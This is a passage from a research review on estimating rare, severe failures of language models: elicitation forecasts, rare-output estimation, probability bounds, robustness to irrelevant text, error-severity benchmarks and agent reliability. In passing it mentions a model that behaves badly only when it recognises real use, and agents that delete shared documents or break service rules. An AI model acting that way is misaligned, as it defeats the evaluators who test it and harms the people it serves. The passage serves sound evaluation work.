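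- **Missing kinds of prompt.** A dangerous kind that is absent from the test makes the forecast too low.

Forecasts can be too high as well as dangerously low. On a wider collection of real conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast five other scores, including response length and an automatic toxicity rating. With 5,000 test prompts, the forecasts for four of the five scores were too high on average, possibly because some scores have a ceiling, so the true values level off while the line keeps rising. For a measure of offensive opening words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000. A developer therefore can't make the method safe just by adding a standard margin.

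Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to have a more predictable tail. In a test where a model had to keep a password secret, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. Without a safeguard, though, training could improve the forecast by making the model worse, so an accurate forecast does not show that the risk is low. In one such run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

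Both papers mostly assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. They suggest updating the forecast with prompts from actual use, which would help with gradual change but give little warning of a new kind of attack. Checking a forecast requires running the prompts, so their largest forecasts covered 90,000 prompts for worst-query risk and 500,000 for aggregate risk. Nobody has checked how accurate the forecasts are for billions of prompts.

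### Failures that a search cannot find

Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied a simplified version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. They built inputs from randomly chosen tokens and estimated how often the model would respond with a particular token. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

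Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once. To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran the models about 4.3 billion times, which was practical because the models had only one, two or four layers. Even that many runs would produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, so the rarest "true" values were uncertain.

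The researchers tried importance sampling, this time over inputs, and a second method that needs no examples of the failure. The better version of the second method splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,536 real ones, and the estimate is the share of the artificial states that would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate than the second method, and both beat plain sampling.

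Wu and Hilton still favour more work on the second approach, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. They give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. The same difficulty could arise with a model that behaves badly only when it recognises signs of real use. If testers can't find those signs, importance sampling will give an estimate of zero.

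Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that such zeros are common for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had handled the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known true probabilities before scoring, but a developer with a real model would not know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that can handle zeros directly.

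They also adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. An event with a 1 in 100,000 chance might consist of five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The method starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each step. The copies come from a simplified statistical description of the model's internal states, so the estimate will be biased if that description is wrong.

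Which method came out best depended on how the scoring treated errors in each direction. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, multilevel splitting was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's second approach on two of the three models and about equal on the third. The rule that Wu and Hilton had used punishes underestimates more. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty is:

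p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under such penalties, the older approach could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on the use. For a failure that could be catastrophic, an estimate that is usually too high may be preferable, but false alarms also do harm if they divert testers from real problems.

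All of this work used very small models and single-token outputs. A developer who feared one particular token could block it, and most harmful responses are much longer than one token.

### Bounds that come with a guarantee

An estimate of a prompt's elicitation probability can be too high or too low. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead calculate a lower bound on it. They treat the possible responses as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful responses would give the exact elicitation probability, but the tree is far too large to search completely.

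A partial search still gives a valid lower bound, because any harmful responses it misses could only add to the total. The method first searches the parts of the tree that look most likely to contain harm. If this guess is poor, the bound will be low. Continuing the search can raise the bound but never lowers it.

The researchers compared this with plain sampling, giving each method about 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was always zero. Its 95% confidence upper bounds were between about 4% and 28%. These are loose because 1,000 tokens yield few responses, only about 11 where the bound was 28%. The tree search gave lower bounds above zero in nearly every setting, but they ranged from about 1 in a million down to less than 1 in 10³³. In one typical case, the elicitation probability was somewhere between 4 in 10 million and 5%.

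A lower bound can prove that a risk exists but not that a model is safe, because a very low bound may only mean that the search missed harmful responses. The search also produces examples of harmful responses that a developer can use in training. The guarantee depends on the definition of harm. In several of the experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, so the bound applied only to how often those words would appear.

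Evidence that a model is safe requires an upper bound on its risk. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates one for a language model that runs with a safety filter. The true risk stays below the bound with a stated probability, such as 95%. The calculation combines two statistical methods because either may give the tighter bound in a given case. *Lumos* (2025) calculates bounds on how often a model responds safely when testers add randomly chosen attacks to a request. With 50 attacks per request, the highest lower bound on the chance of a safe response was 79%. For one request to Llama-3.2-3B, the bounds were 4% and 95%.

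Under the 3/n rule, plain sampling needs about three million responses without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in a million. Importance sampling can produce an estimate that small from far fewer responses, but the estimate may be too low if the altered model rarely gives the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give.

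## Models with equal averages and different tails

When two language models have equal average scores, the better choice may depend on the tails. Two studies from 2026 compared tails while average performance stayed about the same. One looked at how much a model's success on each question changes when irrelevant text is added, and the other looked at how serious a model's errors are.

### Irrelevant text that barely changes the average

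In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, such as "nwz grfogdm", in front of test questions. The strings contain no information, so a robust model should answer as it would without them.

They tested eight models on 190 questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers). With reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it.

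For each question i, let Δ_i be the share of answers that were right with the text minus the share that were right without it. The researchers' measure of sensitivity, called instability, is the average size of the change in either direction:

instability = (1/N) × Σ |Δ_i|

Worst-tail degradation is the average drop in success rate over the 10% of questions where Δ_i is lowest. It is a tail average in which each question is a unit and the drop is its loss. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, corrected for chance.

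| Model and test | Accuracy without text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.4, SimpleQA | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

The text lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by about 20 points on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, but gains on other questions offset the losses and left its average unchanged. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3 had similar accuracy and small average changes, but the degradation in the worst tail was seven times as large for Mistral Large 3 as for GPT-5.4.

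Some of the affected questions were easy. Without the added text, GPT-5.4 first computed 22 / 2 + 9 as 19 but corrected itself to 20. In one response with the text, it answered 19.

The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. Noise can't explain this, because the changes in two random halves of the same model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73. A company therefore can't find its own model's fragile questions by testing a different model.

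### How picking the worst questions creates a tail

A tail of large score drops can appear by chance even when the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, with or without some added text. A tester asks every question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, then picks the 50 questions whose scores dropped the most.

On a typical question, chance alone makes the two success rates differ by about 12 points. Some questions happen to have a high success rate in the first batch and a low one in the second, and the tester picks those. The table shows the average drop the tester should expect on them.

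| Runs used to measure the drop | Average drop |
|---|---|
| The same runs used to pick the questions | About 27 points |
| New runs with the text, old runs without it | About 14 points |
| New runs both with and without the text | 0 points |

The average change over all 500 questions would usually be within 1.4 points of zero, so the tester would see a stable average and a very bad tail, which is the pattern the study was designed to find. Selecting the highest score from a reward model creates the same kind of bias, known as the optimiser's curse. The tester must repeat both batches because the chosen questions were lucky without the text as well as unlucky with it. Repeating only one batch removes only half of the error, as the second row of the table shows.

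Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of chance using only answers given without the text. They randomly drew mock "with text" and "without text" groups from these answers, calculated the worst-tail degradation between the groups, and repeated this 1,000 times. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the degradation between mock groups averaged 10.6 points, just over half of the 20.6 points they had observed. The difference, 10.0 points, is the figure in the first table. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, chance accounted for 14.6 of the 22.0 points observed.

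They also ranked the questions on half of the runs, measured the drop on the other half, and then swapped the halves. GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro averaged 12.0 points over 200 random splits, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 18.4.

Correcting for noise can change which model looks worse. On MMLU-Pro, the uncorrected figure was larger for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (29.9 points) than for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (25.8). Subtracting the estimated noise reversed the order, to 15.9 for DeepSeek and 17.6 for Gemini. With split runs, the figure was 20.6 for both models, so the test gives no good reason to prefer either.

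Both corrections can also remove part of a real effect. Suppose the real changes and the noise both follow bell curves with the same spread. Subtracting the noise then recovers about 41% of the true worst-tail degradation, because the combined spread is smaller than the sum of the two spreads. Splitting the runs recovers about 58%, because half the runs don't reliably identify the worst questions. The split result is still an unbiased estimate of the degradation on the questions it selects.

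Reusing runs can also create false patterns elsewhere. The researchers tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicted how much the text would change its success rate. On one scale, the correlation was 0.66 when they calculated both measures from the same runs, but 0.21 when they used separate runs.

### What makes the worst tail larger or smaller

When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step before answering, its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. A low reasoning setting also reduced GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation considerably, but going from medium to high did not reduce it further.

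Training that improves the average can make the tail worse. The base version of Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on MMLU, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 78.5%. Adding irrelevant text changed the average score by close to zero for both, but worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 points in the base version to 40.7 in the trained one. The comparison used the probability of the right answer, read directly from each model, so sampling noise did not affect it.

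Few people will put random letters in front of a question, but the researchers found similar instability with web pages and with earlier, unrelated questions and answers. Low degradation doesn't always mean that a model is robust. GPT-4.1's worst-tail degradation on Humanity's Last Exam was 5.4 points, but it had answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly without the added text, so there was little room for degradation.

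### Measuring how serious errors are

Two models can also make the same number of errors but differ in how serious those errors are. Wind and colleagues divided wrong answers to radiology questions into high-risk and other errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scores answers to general questions on a finer scale, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer scores 0, a moderate error such as the wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer built around a false central claim scores 3, and a largely invented answer scores 4.

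The benchmark has 10,000 questions in eight subjects, all written by a language model. Wang gave them to 21 models with publicly available weights and had two other language models score each answer. If the two scores were within a point of each other, the answer got their average. Otherwise, a third model also scored it, and the answer got the median of the three scores.

Wang then summarised each model's severity distribution with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

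log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the number of errors with severity at least m, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^b, so a small b means severe errors are relatively common.

Wang's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B. Both were wrong on 58.6% of questions, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a slope of 0.655 and Ministral-14B had a slope of 1.122. If these slopes held across the scale, 4.9% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors at severity 1 or more would reach severity 3, compared with 0.6% of Ministral-14B's. Of 210 pairs of models, Wang reports 85 with error rates within 5 points of each other and slopes whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

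### The two models had equally many severe errors

Wang also published how often each model's answers reached each severity level. The rates for these two models, as shares of all questions, do not match the prediction.

| Severity at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| 2.0 | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| 2.5 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 3.5 | 0.05% | 0.08% |

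The rates come from a run of about 4,000 questions, so each model gave about 17 answers with a severity of 3 or more. Ministral-14B, which supposedly had the lighter tail, gave more answers with a severity of 2.5 or more.

The slopes are misleading because they start at different severities. For each model, the software chose the starting point from which the line fitted best, then calculated:

b = 0.434 / (mean severity − starting severity + 0.25)

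The mean covers only errors at or above the starting severity. In the full run of 10,000 questions, the line started at 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and at 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so DeepSeek's slope mostly describes small mistakes and Ministral's describes only serious ones.

Using the published rates and the same starting point for both models removes most of the difference. The slopes for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B are 0.81 and 0.80 from 1.5, and 1.19 and 1.18 from 2.0. From 2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 has the flatter slope, 0.93 against 1.12, but only about 44 of its answers and 73 of Ministral-14B's were that severe, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

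The problem extends beyond this pair. If b measured how heavy a model's tail is, models with a higher b should have a smaller share of severe errors, giving a strong negative correlation across the 21 models. Wang found a correlation of +0.13. For example, Gemma-3-4B had a higher b than Gemma-2-27B (0.98 against 0.62), but about nine times as many answers at severity 3 or above.

Wang also reports that larger models have heavier severity tails. Among 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the correlation between size and slope was −0.56, but it became +0.84 when every line started at 1.5 and +0.79 when every line started at 0.5. Wang's explanation for the heavier tails is that larger models make fewer small slips, but a higher share of their errors are catastrophic inventions. The choice of starting points could also explain the result. In the full run, the line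 started at 3.0 for five of the six smallest dense models and at 0.5 for Gemma-2-27B.

### How reliable the severity scores are

The automated judges often disagreed. The reliability of a single judge's score was 0.37, and the reliability of two judges' average was 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement. A person checked 340 answers with a score of 2.0 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a separate check of 100 answers, the judges gave nine a severity of 3 or more, and the human rater agreed on two of them. Nine answers are too few for a precise error rate, but if most of the severe scores are wrong, only a few of the 17 answers scored as severe for each model may actually be severe.

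Three people also scored 519 answers from 15 of the models. The reliability of their average score was 0.85, much better than the judges'. Wang says the 85 pairs come from human scores, but 519 answers can't support that number. The six models without human ratings can't be compared on this evidence, and the other 15 have only about 35 rated answers each. The slopes from human ratings ranged from 0.72 to 1.27. By Wang's formula for the standard error, even the 95% confidence intervals of the two most extreme models would overlap, since one would reach up to about 0.98 and the other down to about 0.81.

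Wang mentions a much larger set of 186,521 human-scored answers, but the appendix cited for it contains results from the automated judges. The slopes of 0.655 and 1.122 also appear in tables based on those judges' scores. With automated scores alone, the number of pairs falls from 85 to 31.

Wang set criteria for several checks in advance and reported the failures. One check used errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.44, below the required 0.75, and only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number. Another check merged some of the nine severity levels and ranked the models by slope again. The new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five, both below the required 0.85. The ranking therefore depends on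 fine distinctions between severity levels, but in an early trial the human rater could reliably tell only six of the nine levels apart.

The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. Wang also compared the number of severe errors without fitting a slope. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly in their number of errors at severity 3 or above.

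Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B, for instance, were wrong on 58.9% and 59.2% of questions, but Mistral Medium 3's answers reached severity 2 on 16.1% of questions and Qwen3-Next-80B's on 5.6%. The judges were too harsh on some models more often than on others, and 15% to 55% of a model's 2.0 scores were undeserved. Even if Mistral Medium 3 had the highest share of undeserved scores and Qwen3-Next-80B the lowest, Mistral Medium 3's corrected rate would still be higher, at 8.2% compared with 4.9%. This correction doesn't change scores above 2.0, though many of those are probably too high as well.

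### Rare, severe violations by AI agents

Severity matters even more for agents, which can delete files or spend money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents.

Researchers at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where an agent can break rules by refunding the wrong amount or failing to check a customer's identity. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify violations and rate their severity. The newest models broke the rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare but still occurred.

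Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score but keep safety separate, because averaging it with the others could hide rare disasters. Their safety score is:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

The safety score is also an average, so agents with the same score can differ in how severe their worst violations are. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits severe violations in 1% of tasks.

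Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows both how often agents avoid violations and how severe their violations are, so readers can see differences that the combined safety score hides. The agents in fifth and sixth place both have a reliability score of 0.84 and a safety score of 0.98, and they avoid violations in 96% of tasks. But the average severity of their violations is 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other.

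These averages may be based on very few violations. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors, so the researchers used the other 26 and ran each five times. A violation rate of 4% would mean about five violations in 130 runs. An agent with no severe violations on the 26 tasks could still commit them on up to 11% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. Removing the faulty tasks improved the safety scores of nearly all the agents, so some of the apparent failures were caused by errors in the benchmark.

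### What a benchmark should report about its tail

A benchmark should report the number of cases in the tail as well as the rate. Readers can judge how uncertain a comparison is from "17 severe errors in 4,000 answers", but "4,250 per million" makes the same result look much more precise. The benchmark should use the same cut-off for every model and set it before anyone sees the results. Wang recommends publishing b alongside the error rate, but the number of errors at each level of severity would be more informative and would not depend on a fitted line.

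Tail measures are easier to interpret next to the average. *SHARP* reports a model's mean risk and how much the risk varies between prompts, alongside its tail average. Benchmarks should also describe where their prompts come from, because the tail depends on which prompts are used. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* defines a model's tail risk only in relation to a stated distribution of prompts.

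Researchers who select a benchmark's worst cases by their results should report how many times the model answered each question and measure the selected cases on separate runs. This takes a lot of computation. The test with irrelevant text used 40 answers to each question, or 20,000 per model for a set of 500 questions.

Human reviewers should check the answers that the judges marked as severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had only about 34 of these between them, so one person could have read them all. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the other answers, because the judges may have missed severe errors.

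Benchmarks also need enough questions. Even if every severity score were correct, a tester would need about 5,800 questions per model to have an 80% chance of telling a severe error rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8%.
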